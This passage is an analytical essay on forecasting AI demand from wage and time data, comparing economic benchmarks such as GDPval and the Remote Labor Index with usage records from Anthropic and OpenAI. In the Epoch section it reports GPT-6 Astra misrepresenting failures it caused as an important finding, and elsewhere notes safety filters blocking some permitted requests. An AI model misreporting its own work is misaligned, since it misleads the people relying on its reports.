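To check the model's judgements, the researchers also had lawyers, software developers, human resources managers, secretaries and customer service representatives compare pairs of tasks, and kept 10 or 11 careful respondents from each group. They measured agreement between the model's ranking and each group's combined ranking with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings have the same order and −1 if one reverses the other. The τ values ranged from 0.50 for customer service representatives, just short of statistical significance, to 0.66 for human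 resources managers. Without ties, a τ of 0.50 means the two rankings put three out of four pairs in the same order. Individual workers agreed with their own group's combined ranking about as well, with averages from 0.46 to 0.67.

This is encouraging, but all five groups do mostly desk work, so we learn little about how well the method handles massage therapists or forest workers. The workers also checked only which tasks take longer, not how many hours each one takes. The researchers largely trusted O*NET's task frequencies and only spot-checked them.

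Multiplying a task's average frequency by its average duration can also misstate the time spent on it. Suppose one worker takes six calls of 10 minutes each and another takes two calls of 30 minutes each. Both spend an hour on the phone, but the averages are four calls and 20 minutes, which gives 80 minutes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that they would overstate a task's time if faster workers do it more often.

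### Exposure ratings and what time changes

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues applied their time shares to exposure ratings. The standard rating system comes from Eloundou and colleagues. They asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality, and sorted tasks into three main classes:

- E0: no.
- E1: yes, using a chatbot alone.
- E2: only with additional software built on the model.

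They then calculated three scores for each occupation, counting core tasks double:

α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

If 20% of an occupation's weighted tasks are E1 and 60% are E2, its scores are 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80. The middle score gives half credit to E2 tasks, which depend on software that somebody still has to build.

Both people and GPT-4 rated the tasks. The people were the researchers themselves and annotators who knew OpenAI's models well, not workers in the occupations. For α, the people and the model agreed 81% of the time, but they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance, because each put only about 15% of tasks in E1. The correlation between their ratings was only 0.22 for α and 0.59 for β.

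Eloundou and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a language model alone could speed up about 15% of US workers' tasks this much, and that additional software would raise the share to between 47% and 56%. The estimates describe the technology of that time, but *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) points out that researchers still use the scores.

In a newer method from Wan and colleagues, a language model plays a worker who goes through a task step by step and estimates the time saved on each step. For taking restaurant reservations, an updated version of the older kind of rating put the saving at 80–100%, but the simulation put it at 0–25%, because a chatbot without access to the restaurant's systems can't manage a waiting list. When the threshold for exposure was 25% of time saved, at least half of the tasks were exposed in 47% of occupations according to the simulation,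 and in 69% according to the older kind of rating. The most common obstacle was the need for physical interaction.

A low exposure rating is a poor reason to drop a task from a forecast about general AI, since the rating may only reflect what a particular chatbot couldn't do. But the ratings show how much the choice of weights matters. Weighting tasks by time cuts the exposure of massage therapists from 44% to 16%. It cuts the exposure of forest and conservation workers from 29% to about 4%, because checking regulations and tallying trees take little time compared with felling trees and driving bulldozers. For actuaries, exposure rises from 37% to 89%. Much of their task list consists of negotiating, explaining and testifying, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that actuaries spend most of the day on calculation and analysis.

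Weighting tasks by time tends to lower exposure for most occupations and raise it for the most exposed. Eleven occupations drop out of the top 25, nine of them clerical or customer service jobs. Their replacements include actuaries, statisticians, economists, judicial law clerks and creative writers.

Clerical work was still exposed after weighting by time. Four of the eleven occupations that dropped out of the top 25 had higher exposure than before. One of these, bookkeeping clerks, rose from 76% to 80%, but other occupations rose further, and the score needed for the top 25 went up from 73% to 87%. Telemarketers fell only from 90% to 86%. A developer who read just the two lists might mistakenly stop working on clerical tasks.

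### Testing how far the ranking depends on the choices

Mouchel and colleagues had seven language models rate all 18,796 tasks again, assuming a more capable AI system that can browse the web and use office software. They then adjusted the combined ratings using records of how people use Anthropic's Claude models. Under the adjusted ratings, fewer workers are exposed than under the 2023 ratings if tasks that need additional software get half credit, but more are exposed if those tasks get no credit. Mouchel and colleagues describe the amount of credit as a choice that no data can settle, and recommend reporting results under the alternatives.

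A forecast of requests needs the same treatment. In the invented economy, personal care ranks first by both hours and wages when physical work is included. Software repair would overtake personal care by wages only if repairers spent more than 45% of their time on it, instead of 30%. If the developer includes only digital work, software repair ranks first by wages, but record-keeping ranks first by hours, with 63% of the total.

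Even when the tasks are ranked by wages, software repair's lead over record-keeping is uncertain. Record-keeping would match it if it took up 18% of those workers' time instead of 10%, a difference of about 34 minutes in a seven-hour day. The time-share estimates can easily be wrong by that much. The developer would do well to ask some of the record-keepers how they spend their day before putting software first.

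## Turning paid work into test problems

A developer who has ranked software repair above record-keeping knows which to test first but still needs test problems. For each kind of work, someone has to write a specific request, gather the files that go with it, find a competent person's attempt for comparison, and decide what counts as success. OpenAI took its problems from the occupations with the highest total wages in national statistics. Other groups have used finished freelance jobs, the fields where they expect AI to earn the most, and the daily work of their own staff. Each choice of source is also a guess about which work matters, and the resulting scores differ widely.

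### GDPval: starting from the wage bill

Patwardhan and colleagues built GDPval from the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. In each sector, they chose up to five occupations with the highest total wages among those that are mostly digital. A language model labelled every O*NET task as digital or not, and an occupation counted as mostly digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its work, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. This left 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. The test leaves out all tasks from occupations below the 60% cutoff, including valuable digital ones.

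Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable a professional produced in response. Other professionals reviewed each task an average of five times. OpenAI has published 220 tasks, five per occupation, as a "gold" subset, and the results below come from this subset.

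Each task also has a dollar value, which is its estimated hours multiplied by the occupation's median hourly wage. The task's writer estimates the hours, and reviewers check the estimate. A report that takes five hours in an occupation with a median wage of $35 an hour is worth $175, about the median value in the gold subset. Patwardhan and colleagues think median wages probably understate what the task writers' time would cost, because the writers were unusually experienced.

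GDPval's main score doesn't depend on the dollar value of the tasks. The cheapest gold task is worth $12.59 and the most expensive $4,114.20, and they count equally. An occupation's total wages affect whether it is included but not how much it counts, because every included occupation has the same number of tasks. Weighting tasks by value would probably have lowered the scores at launch, since the models did best on tasks that take a person under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones.

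Experts from the relevant occupation scored the deliverables by comparing them without labels, typically spending more than an hour on each comparison. The blinding was imperfect because, for example, OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally included its own name in its output. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, so the results depend a good deal on who does the grading.

In the first round, in September 2025, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Its win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which graders judged its work at least as good as the professional's, was 47.6%. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in February that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the experts and that Claude Opus 4.6 was probably ahead of them. Scores could in principle keep rising past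 parity until a model wins every comparison, and OpenAI could then replace the human deliverables with those of a stronger AI.

Win rates can also help show whether using an AI would save money. A gold task takes an expert 404 minutes on average and costs $361, while checking an AI's attempt takes 109 minutes and costs $86. On these figures, trying the AI first and having the expert do the task if it fails saves money only if the AI succeeds more than about 24% of the time (86 ÷ 361). GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons, so using it would have raised the cost. GPT-5 won 39%, which lowers the expected cost by 15%, to about $306. GPT-5 looks 474 times cheaper than the expert if the comparison leaves out the cost of checking its work and redoing failed tasks.

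This calculation leaves out the cost of serious mistakes. When other experts re-examined the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a human's, they rated about 3% catastrophic, meaning that using them could have done harm, for example through a wrong diagnosis, and roughly another quarter unfit for use. The most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but the human's was better.

### The Remote Labor Index: starting from finished contracts

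*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses jobs that people have sold, rather than tasks written for a test. The researchers started from the 64 categories of work on the freelance marketplace Upwork. They dropped categories that involve physical labour (such as local photography), take time to show results (such as search-engine optimisation), or produce work that graders could not easily inspect in a web browser (such as back-end programming). They then advertised a job in each of the 43 remaining categories and paid freelancers an average of $41 for samples of past work. They kept 240 of the 550 initial projects. Most came from freelancers' past jobs, but a few dozen were specially commissioned or were examples of digital work found online.

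Each project includes the brief, the input files, the finished deliverable, the hours it took and its price. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the largest took more than 100 hours and cost more than $10,000. Because the finished job has a price, a forecaster doesn't need to divide a salary among tasks. But freelance prices have their own bias. The average project paid about $22 an hour, against about $54 for GDPval's gold tasks, presumably in part because freelancers on Upwork compete with people in countries where wages are lower. A forecaster who switched from salaries to freelance prices would therefore give the same hour of work much less weight.

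The mix of the 240 projects also doesn't match what clients buy, because the researchers placed one advert per category regardless of how much clients spend on it. The researchers do show that the projects' completion times match those of a random sample of Upwork jobs. The projects also cover much more design, video, audio and 3D modelling than earlier tests, which concentrated on software, research and writing.

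Human graders compare the AI's deliverable with the freelancer's and give it one of three marks:

1. It doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's work, or is so much worse that a reasonable client would reject it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is better overall than the freelancer's work.

The automation rate is the share of projects that get a 2 or a 3. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's leaderboard page, reports 94.4% agreement among graders, using majority votes of three. That figure is less impressive because graders can easily agree when almost every project fails. At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. Common problems included amateurish work, truncated videos, corrupt files, and a house whose design changed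 from one view to the next.

With so few successes, the automation rate could hardly distinguish one system from another. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also had graders compare AI deliverables with each other, and turned the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Human work has a fixed rating of 1,000, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one that graders prefer the higher-rated work. Newer models had higher ratings than older ones, even though nearly all of them failed nearly all of the projects.

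The automation rate has since risen quickly. In July 2026, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the index, reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic released a successor, which it describes in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The successor scored 41.3%, or about 99 of the 240 projects, according to Anthropic's published comparisons, cited in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%.

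Part of this increase from 2.5% to 15.8% comes from changes to the test set-up rather than better models. At launch, each agent could spend at most $30 per project. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The agents also had up to 24 hours, a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticised each draft until it approved one or the money ran out. This set-up is probably closer to how a firm would use an agent on a job worth hundreds of dollars.

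People still have to do the grading. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge, calibrated it on older models and then tried it on two newer ones. The judge gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human graders, and gave Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, compared with 8.33%. One of GPT-5.5's projects helps explain why the AI judge's rates were higher. A client wanted a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. A judge can only notice this by opening the 3D file and looking around, which current agents do badly. The AI judge still put the models in nearly the right order, so it may be good enough for tracking relative progress.

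### GDPx: starting from expected revenue

In *GDPx*, written for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue against building a general-purpose benchmark around shares of GDP or O*NET's occupations, as GDPval does, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where the most capable models earn a high return, not from the economy as a whole. Their benchmark covers eleven domains: chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law, quantitative trading, hardware design, materials science, software engineering, alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), and recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI). They deliberately leave out government, real estate and insurance.

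According to its leaderboard, SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* benchmark has 206 tasks, built with 14 specialist data companies. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 12.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%.

Kan and colleagues have a point about timing, because the wage bill describes what people earn now across the whole economy, while early buyers of AI may be concentrated in a few industries. The wage bill also gives almost no weight to new kinds of work. Few people have jobs in alignment or in automating AI research, so a benchmark built on wages would hardly include either, although AI companies are already using their own models for research.

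But this approach replaces data with a revenue forecast. Anyone can check statisticians' figures for the wage bill and each sector's share of GDP, but there is no way yet to check where the first trillion dollars will come from. If the forecast is wrong, the benchmark will measure the wrong work. Kan and colleagues could answer that using wage data to predict what AI will do is also forecasting. This is true, but a forecaster who starts from wages can at least separate the measurement from the assumption added to it, and can change the assumption without collecting new data.

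Revenue is also a poor stand-in for the number of requests, since a landlord's lease can bring in more revenue than tenants' questions even if the tenants ask more often. A sector can be left out of GDPx and still use AI heavily. Government, for example, was one of the sectors where the best models came close to matching professionals in the first GDPval results, which is, if anything, a reason to expect more requests from it. GDPx may be the better guide for a company choosing a model for its most lucrative research, but its list of domains is too short to predict the whole range of requests.

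Kan and colleagues describe the challenge of building GDPx as making tasks that the best models solve less than 20% of the time and that are hard for the right reasons. The finance and law tasks are so hard that nearly every model scores zero on them. A law firm therefore can't use the legal tasks to choose between models, and giving law more weight would lower all the scores without changing the ranking. Some other failures occur because safety filters in models such as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra sometimes block requests in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Low scores in those fields can therefore reflect what the developer permits as well as what the model can do.

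### Epoch AI: starting from one employer's work

Epoch AI argued in its February essay that benchmark tasks tend to be clean and closed-ended because developers want tests they can run often and mark automatically. This criticism only partly fits GDPval, since its main results come from experts who spend an hour on each comparison. As an alternative, an Epoch researcher gave the AI agents of the time three tasks from his own job. One agent rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model, but many of the model's predictions came out wrong. Another wrote an article with so many small errors that the researcher would rather have started again. A third had to copy a finished article from Google Docs into a newsletter platform, and it invented the footnotes. Copying an article to both that platform and Epoch's own website takes the researcher about two hours.

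Epoch later turned this into a regular test. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) gives results for six models on five kinds of staff work, including graphic design and planning research. The models had to gather context and use tools, as the staff do, and Epoch graded their work by the criteria it applies to its employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

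Hong and colleagues say that all of this work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a human employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of the tested models' output that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An employee who trusted the write-up would have drawn a false conclusion, even if the work had met most of the other criteria.

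In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including those two newer ones, and again found that none met the standard for employees. The people setting the standard have the advantage of knowing exactly what the work is for. But the test covers only one small research organisation, whose work is unlikely to resemble that of a hospital or an insurance office. A forecaster would need similar tests from many employers to learn much about paid work in general.

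### Why the scores differ so much

| Benchmark | Source of the work | What the score counts | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Digital occupations with large wage bills | Comparisons won or tied against a professional | 47.6% at launch; parity with experts by February 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly past freelance jobs | Projects that match the freelancer's work and that a client would accept | 41.3% (November 2026) |
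| GDPx | Fields expected to bring in the most AI revenue | Performance on tasks chosen to be hard | 12.0% (November 2026) |
| Epoch's staff tasks | One organisation's regular work | Criteria met | 65% (October 2026) |

Progress between the test dates explains only some of the spread in scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on Epoch's tasks, about 21% on the Remote Labor Index and 9.6% on GDPx, in results published within about two weeks of each other.

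Scores on GDPx are probably low mostly because its tasks were selected to be difficult. Suppose a field has 1,000 typical tasks and a model can do 900 of them. A test-builder who keeps only tasks that the model usually fails might end up with 100 tasks and a score near 10%. That score would be accurate for those 100 tasks but would badly underestimate how much of the field the model can handle. Such a test is useful for detecting progress among the best models, which would all score close to 100% on an easier one.

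Epoch's test has a milder version of the same problem. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If five tasks average 65% and a sixth would score 100%, leaving out the sixth lowers the average from 71% to 65%. As an employer automates more of its work, the remaining tasks will increasingly be ones AI can't do, so the score could stay flat for years while AI takes over most of the original job.

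The grading rule can change the result even when the work is identical. Imagine an AI-written market report that meets 13 of 20 criteria but contains a wrong sales figure. It scores 65% under Epoch's rule. It scores zero under the Remote Labor Index's rule, assuming the client would reject a report with that mistake. In GDPval, it could still win if the professional's report was worse. Mazeika and colleagues considered detailed criteria like Epoch's, but found in early trials that a deliverable could technically meet them and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

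In the autumn of 2025, the best model scored 47.6% on GDPval but only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. More lenient grading can't easily explain the gap, because GDPval's graders were stricter in one respect. Work that a client would accept can lose in GDPval because the human's was a little better, and this was the most common verdict on GPT-5's losses. The same work might well get a passing score of 2 on the Remote Labor Index.

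Longer projects are also only part of the explanation, and the kind of work seems to matter more. The median project on the Remote Labor Index took a person more than twice as long as the median GDPval task, and GDPval's win rates fell as tasks got longer. But the Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the Remote Labor Index stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer. A skilled musician can quickly transcribe a piece of music that a current model can't, while a model can finish in minutes some coding projects that take a person hours. Many of the freelance jobs involve video, animation or 3D models, and a model that writes a good memo may not be able to operate the software these require. Across such varied work, the hours a person needs are a poor measure of how hard a task is for AI, though they may be a fair measure of what it costs an employer.

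A model's score also depends on the tools and information it receives. Instructing GPT-5 to check its files for errors and formatting problems raised its GDPval win rate by five percentage points. Before that, more than half of its PDFs had contained stray black squares. So some of the low scores at launch came from problems that a user could have fixed with a better prompt.

### What the tests take out of the work

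To compare systems fairly, test-builders need problems that are complete, repeatable and possible to grade, but ordinary work often lacks all three qualities. GDPval leaves out tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge (things people know from experience but rarely write down), private personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. The Remote Labor Index leaves out tutoring, customer service and other work that requires direct contact with clients. So neither benchmark tests the conversation in which a client and a professional work out what the job is.

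Turning a freelance project into a test problem makes the request clearer, even if it was unclear at first. The freelancer who did the work supplied the brief and the files, and Mazeika and colleagues asked for anything that was missing. An AI agent taking the test receives the completed package and has nobody to ask. The job is easier in that all the information is there, but harder in that the agent can't show the client a draft before finishing, as a real freelancer can.

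Feedback from colleagues also affects the quality of a piece of work. The researcher in the February essay from Epoch AI thought it unfair to judge the AI's article by its first draft, since his own drafts get many comments. He gave the AI about forty comments over two rounds of feedback. The AI added the missing charts and links, but new problems appeared, and he still preferred to rewrite the piece. A test that accepts only one submission would have missed both the improvement and the new problems.

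Tacit knowledge is harder to put into a file. Hong and colleagues asked Fable 5.1 for a graphic and gave it many examples of Epoch's style. It produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. The examples presumably showed finished charts but not what the designer had decided to leave out.

OpenAI has tried to measure the effect of one of these simplifications. Patwardhan and colleagues rewrote GDPval's requests to leave out details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem, and how to format the result. The new requests averaged 42% of the original length. GPT-5 did worse on them, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The experiment tested only GPT-5, and its win rates can't be compared directly with the main results because it used an earlier version of the gold subset. Professionals would presumably also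 do worse with less information, especially if they couldn't ask questions, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difficulty is peculiar to AI.

It is also unclear which version is closer to real requests. Expert graders judged 89% of the original GDPval requests well specified, meaning that their clarity and detail closely matched what the experts expected at work, and about 8% underspecified. But an employee who receives such a request usually knows the employer, the client and what happened last time. An AI may know none of this, so a request that is clear to an employee can still be underspecified for an AI.

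These omissions matter for forecasting requests even if the test covers the right occupations. A manager might ask for "the usual budget summary" when the folder contains two budgets. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index would score the finished summary but give no credit for asking which budget to use. A developer who expects many such cases could give the AI the vague request, have a person or a second AI play the manager and answer questions, and score both the summary and whether the questions were worth the manager's time.

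## Checking the forecast against what people ask AI to do

A forecaster can compare the forecast's weights with AI companies' records of what people ask. Benchmarks can't replace these records because they don't show whether users will ask an AI to do the tasks in them.

### Comparing usage with the forecast

The comparison has three steps:

1. Assign each conversation in a sample to a task, usually by having a language model read it and pick the closest match in O*NET.
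2. Calculate each task's share of the sample.
3. Divide that share by the task's weight in the forecast. A ratio above 1 means people ask for the task more often than the forecast implies.

In the invented economy, software repair gets 64% of the wages for digital work and record-keeping gets 36%. Suppose a sample of 1,000 conversations has 320 about software repair, 80 about record-keeping, and 600 about recipes, homework and other things that nobody in this economy does for pay. Among the 400 work conversations, software repair has 80%, which is 1.25 times its forecast share, and record-keeping has 20%, which is about 0.6 times its forecast share. These errors are moderate. The larger error is that the forecast gave no weight to the other 600 conversations, and a forecaster who discards them before comparing shares will miss it.

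The ratios also depend on whether the forecast weights work by wages or by hours. Weighted by hours, software repair makes up only 37% of the digital work, so its share of the same conversations is more than twice its forecast share. Since wages are a guide to spending, a wage-weighted forecast is better compared with what users spend, or how much computing their requests take, than with a count of conversations.

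Anthropic made this kind of comparison for scientific research, using 207,049 sessions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), data analysis accounted for 33.7% of Claude sessions and, by Anthropic's estimate, 27.6% of researchers' time, which again gives a ratio of about 1.2. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, data analysis accounted for 48.1% of sessions, a ratio of 1.7. The scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than data analysis, so a forecast weighted by importance would probably have been less accurate than one weighted by time.

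### Assigning conversations to tasks

The first step is the least reliable. Bick and colleagues compared their survey of US workers with task shares from the chat logs of Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. The Copilot figures come from *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 200,000 anonymised conversations. The correlation between any two of the four sources was below 0.4.

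Some disagreement is expected because the products have different users, but Bick and colleagues trace much of it to classification. An O*NET task combines an activity with its purpose in a particular job. Conversations usually don't reveal the user's job, so a classifier tends to choose a generic label. More than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations were labeled "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that activity. Many of these users were probably drafting contracts or writing up research, so a forecaster who took the label literally could greatly overestimate the demand for editing.

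The survey avoids this problem because respondents give their occupation first. About 5,000 adults took part in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Those with jobs saw the ten most important tasks in their occupation and marked which ones they did and which they regularly used AI for. The ten most common tasks made up 22% of AI use in the survey, compared with 46% to 61% in the chat logs. However, the survey doesn't measure how much people use AI for each task, and respondents may overlook AI that is built into other software.

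A user's occupation doesn't determine what they ask for. TechInformed's *OpenAI finds users venturing beyond their job roles with ChatGPT* reports OpenAI's suggestion that workers with fewer resources in their firm ask ChatGPT for help they would otherwise seek from a colleague or specialist. A forecast based on lawyers' pay could therefore be right about the number of legal requests even if office managers send most of them.

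Bick and colleagues suggest that chat logs are better suited to broad activities, such as writing, than to detailed tasks. A forecaster can therefore add up the weights of all the tasks that involve writing before making the comparison. OpenAI now publishes data in broader categories too. Its *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) introduces data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries, which should also help forecasters whose weights come only from the US.

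### Coding and personal questions on Claude

The most detailed public records of this kind are in the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. For the March 2026 report, *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from 5 to 12 February. The conversations came from its chat product, Claude.ai, and from its API (application programming interface), which other software uses to send requests to a model. Automated classifiers matched each conversation to an O*NET task and labelled it as work, coursework or personal, so researchers could study totals without reading individual conversations.

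Computer and mathematical tasks, mainly coding, accounted for 35% of conversations on Claude.ai, but the occupations that do this work make up only 4% of US employment. Weighting employment by wages would explain little of the gap, since even if these workers earned twice the average, they would receive only 8% of total wages. Claude had a reputation for coding and attracted many programmers, so the gap reflects Anthropic's customers as much as general demand.

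Use of Claude.ai became more varied between November 2025 and February 2026, with the ten most common tasks falling from 24% of conversations to 19%. One cause was that coding moved to the API, where Claude Code breaks a job into many small calls that the classifier labels as separate tasks. People's reasons for using Claude also changed. Personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of the total, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. If every conversation was for work, coursework or personal use, then work stayed at 46% and the share gained by personal use came from coursework.

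Anthropic also assigns each conversation a wage, based on the average hourly pay of US workers who do the matching task. The average on Claude.ai fell by only 3%, from $49.30 to $47.90, mostly because people asked more simple factual questions, such as who won a match, and did less of their coding there. The average reflects which occupations the requests resemble, but it can't show whether anyone would have paid for the work. For example, a tenant's question about a break clause would be valued at a lawyer's wage even if the tenant would never have paid a lawyer.

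For the next edition, in June 2026, Anthropic replaced its one-week samples with continuous sampling. Personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, when people turned from business letters and slides to emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A forecaster who checked only that week would badly overestimate the demand for tax advice.

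### How much use is for work

Aaron Chatterji and colleagues' *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) studied more than 1.5 million conversations and found that 73% of use had nothing to do with work (Tech.co, *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds*). ChatGPT then had 700 million users, who sent 18 billion messages a week. David Deming, a Harvard economist who wrote the study with OpenAI's economists, said the findings were not a good story for people predicting huge productivity gains (Harvard Gazette, *ChatGPT usage appears 'more wholesome and practical' than researchers expected*, 2025).

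The balance doesn't seem to have shifted sharply since. OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* describes the split between work and other use on consumer accounts as in line with past trends. But OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, and OpenAI warns that the data probably under-represent business and technical use. The 73% is therefore a poor estimate of how much of all AI use is personal.

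Counting people instead of messages gives a more even split between work and other uses. In May 2026, Bick and colleagues found that 45% of US workers used generative AI for their jobs, while 55% of adults under 65 used it for other purposes. Average weekly time among those who used it for work had been flat since late 2024, while time spent on other uses had risen slightly.

A list of paid tasks can cover some personal requests too. In Anthropic's June data, 42% of conversations that produced a translation were for work and 44% were personal. Preparing an AI for paid translation would also prepare it fairly well for the personal kind. Plans and strategies were similarly divided, though the personal ones were mostly for things like trips and workouts. Creative writing is harder to predict from paid work. More than 80% of it was personal, and much of that was fan fiction, poetry and invented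 worlds, while the paid kind was mostly video scripts, screenplays and speeches.

People also want different kinds of output outside work. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something or carry out a task at work as they are elsewhere. Outside work, they mostly ask for information or clarification. Similarly, in Anthropic's data, 20% of work conversations produced a document or report, compared with 6% of personal ones. Personal conversations most often ended in an explanation (25%) or a recommendation (22%). A benchmark of reports and spreadsheets therefore tests the wrong kind of output for many personal requests, even when it covers the right subjects.

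In its ATLAS study of July 2026, Google matched work conversations to O*NET and the rest to activities in the American Time Use Survey, an official survey of how people spend their day. The comparison can therefore include unpaid activities, which would have to be assigned to the nearest job if only an occupational list were used.

### Chat, programming interfaces and agents

*New building blocks for understanding AI use* (Anthropic, 2026) treats Claude.ai as a record of consumer use and Anthropic's API as mostly a record of business use. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the API. A forecaster with only the chat records might have concluded that people were losing interest in coding help, when much of the work had moved to the API.

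API users are also more likely to hand over a whole task, with no person checking each step. Customer service is common in API traffic, including automated help with payments and billing. Sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting emails to them, at least doubled its share between November and February, as did monitoring markets and proposing trades. Firms pay people to do these tasks, so API traffic is probably a fairer test of the paid-work proxy than consumer chat.

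The same division exists within companies. In a sample of more than 10 million messages from business customers, OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* found that writing was the most common use of ChatGPT. Nearly 75% of messages to agents, which can edit files and operate software, were for coding or for running systems or other agents. In June 2026, Codex produced 64% of the combined output of Codex and ChatGPT, measured in tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write).

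Agents make it hard to say what counts as one request. In Anthropic's June data, a typical chat that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session that produced one took a single human prompt. A forecaster who counts messages would therefore give the same blog post 13 times as much weight in chat. Counting API calls would instead give more weight to agent work, since one coding job can generate many calls.

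Counting tokens avoids some of this trouble and gives the paid-work proxy some support. Anthropic divided work conversations into three groups by the median wage of the matching occupation. A typical conversation in the top group used about twice as many tokens as one in the bottom group. But there were large exceptions. For example, pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about their tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens.

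Users also choose more expensive models for better-paid work. For each additional $10 in a task's hourly wage, the share of conversations using Opus, then Anthropic's most capable class of model, rose by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai and 2.8 points in the API. Wages may therefore be a better predictor of how much people will spend on AI than of how often they will use it.

### Do gains on GDPval predict business use?

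OpenAI has compared gains on GDPval directly with business use. In *The demand for frontier intelligence*, published on 2 December 2026, Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar studied how customers on two paid plans, ChatGPT Business and ChatGPT Enterprise, used frontier reasoning models. These are OpenAI's most capable models, and they typically work on harder problems for longer. The study covers the releases of GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 in September.

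According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), weekly requests to frontier reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active user between 20 April and 22 November. Requests to all models rose 1.4-fold, so the frontier models' share of requests grew about 2.5-fold. Technical staff used frontier models more than administrative or sales staff did, but the differences could be modest. The share of messages sent to frontier models was only 1.18 times as high for the average user in a research department as for the average business user.

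Mokski and Sarkar then compared how much GPT-5.6 had improved on GDPval in each of 19 departments with how fast the frontier models' share of usage had grown there, relative to its starting level. The correlation was 0.34, so differences in benchmark gains account for about 12% (0.34 squared) of the variation in growth between departments.

Nineteen departments are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. If we treat them as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so the data are compatible with no relationship and also with a fairly strong one. Errors in the GDPval scores would tend to push the correlation towards zero, so the true figure could well be higher than 0.34. The correlation could also have a common cause. OpenAI credits some of its recent progress in office work to targeted efforts to improve on evaluations such as GDPval. If it targeted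 fields where customers were already moving to better models, GDPval scores and the use of better models would rise together even if users didn't respond to the improvement.

The study also measures growth in each department's use of frontier models, which is narrower than the mix of requests. Suppose a human resources department doubles the share of its messages that go to a frontier model, but still sends only 1% of the company's messages. The study would count it as fast-growing, although few people ask for its kind of work. The correlation is therefore evidence about whether people switch to a better model once it improves at their work. To test the paid-work proxy, OpenAI would need to compare each department's share of all requests with its share of the wage bill.

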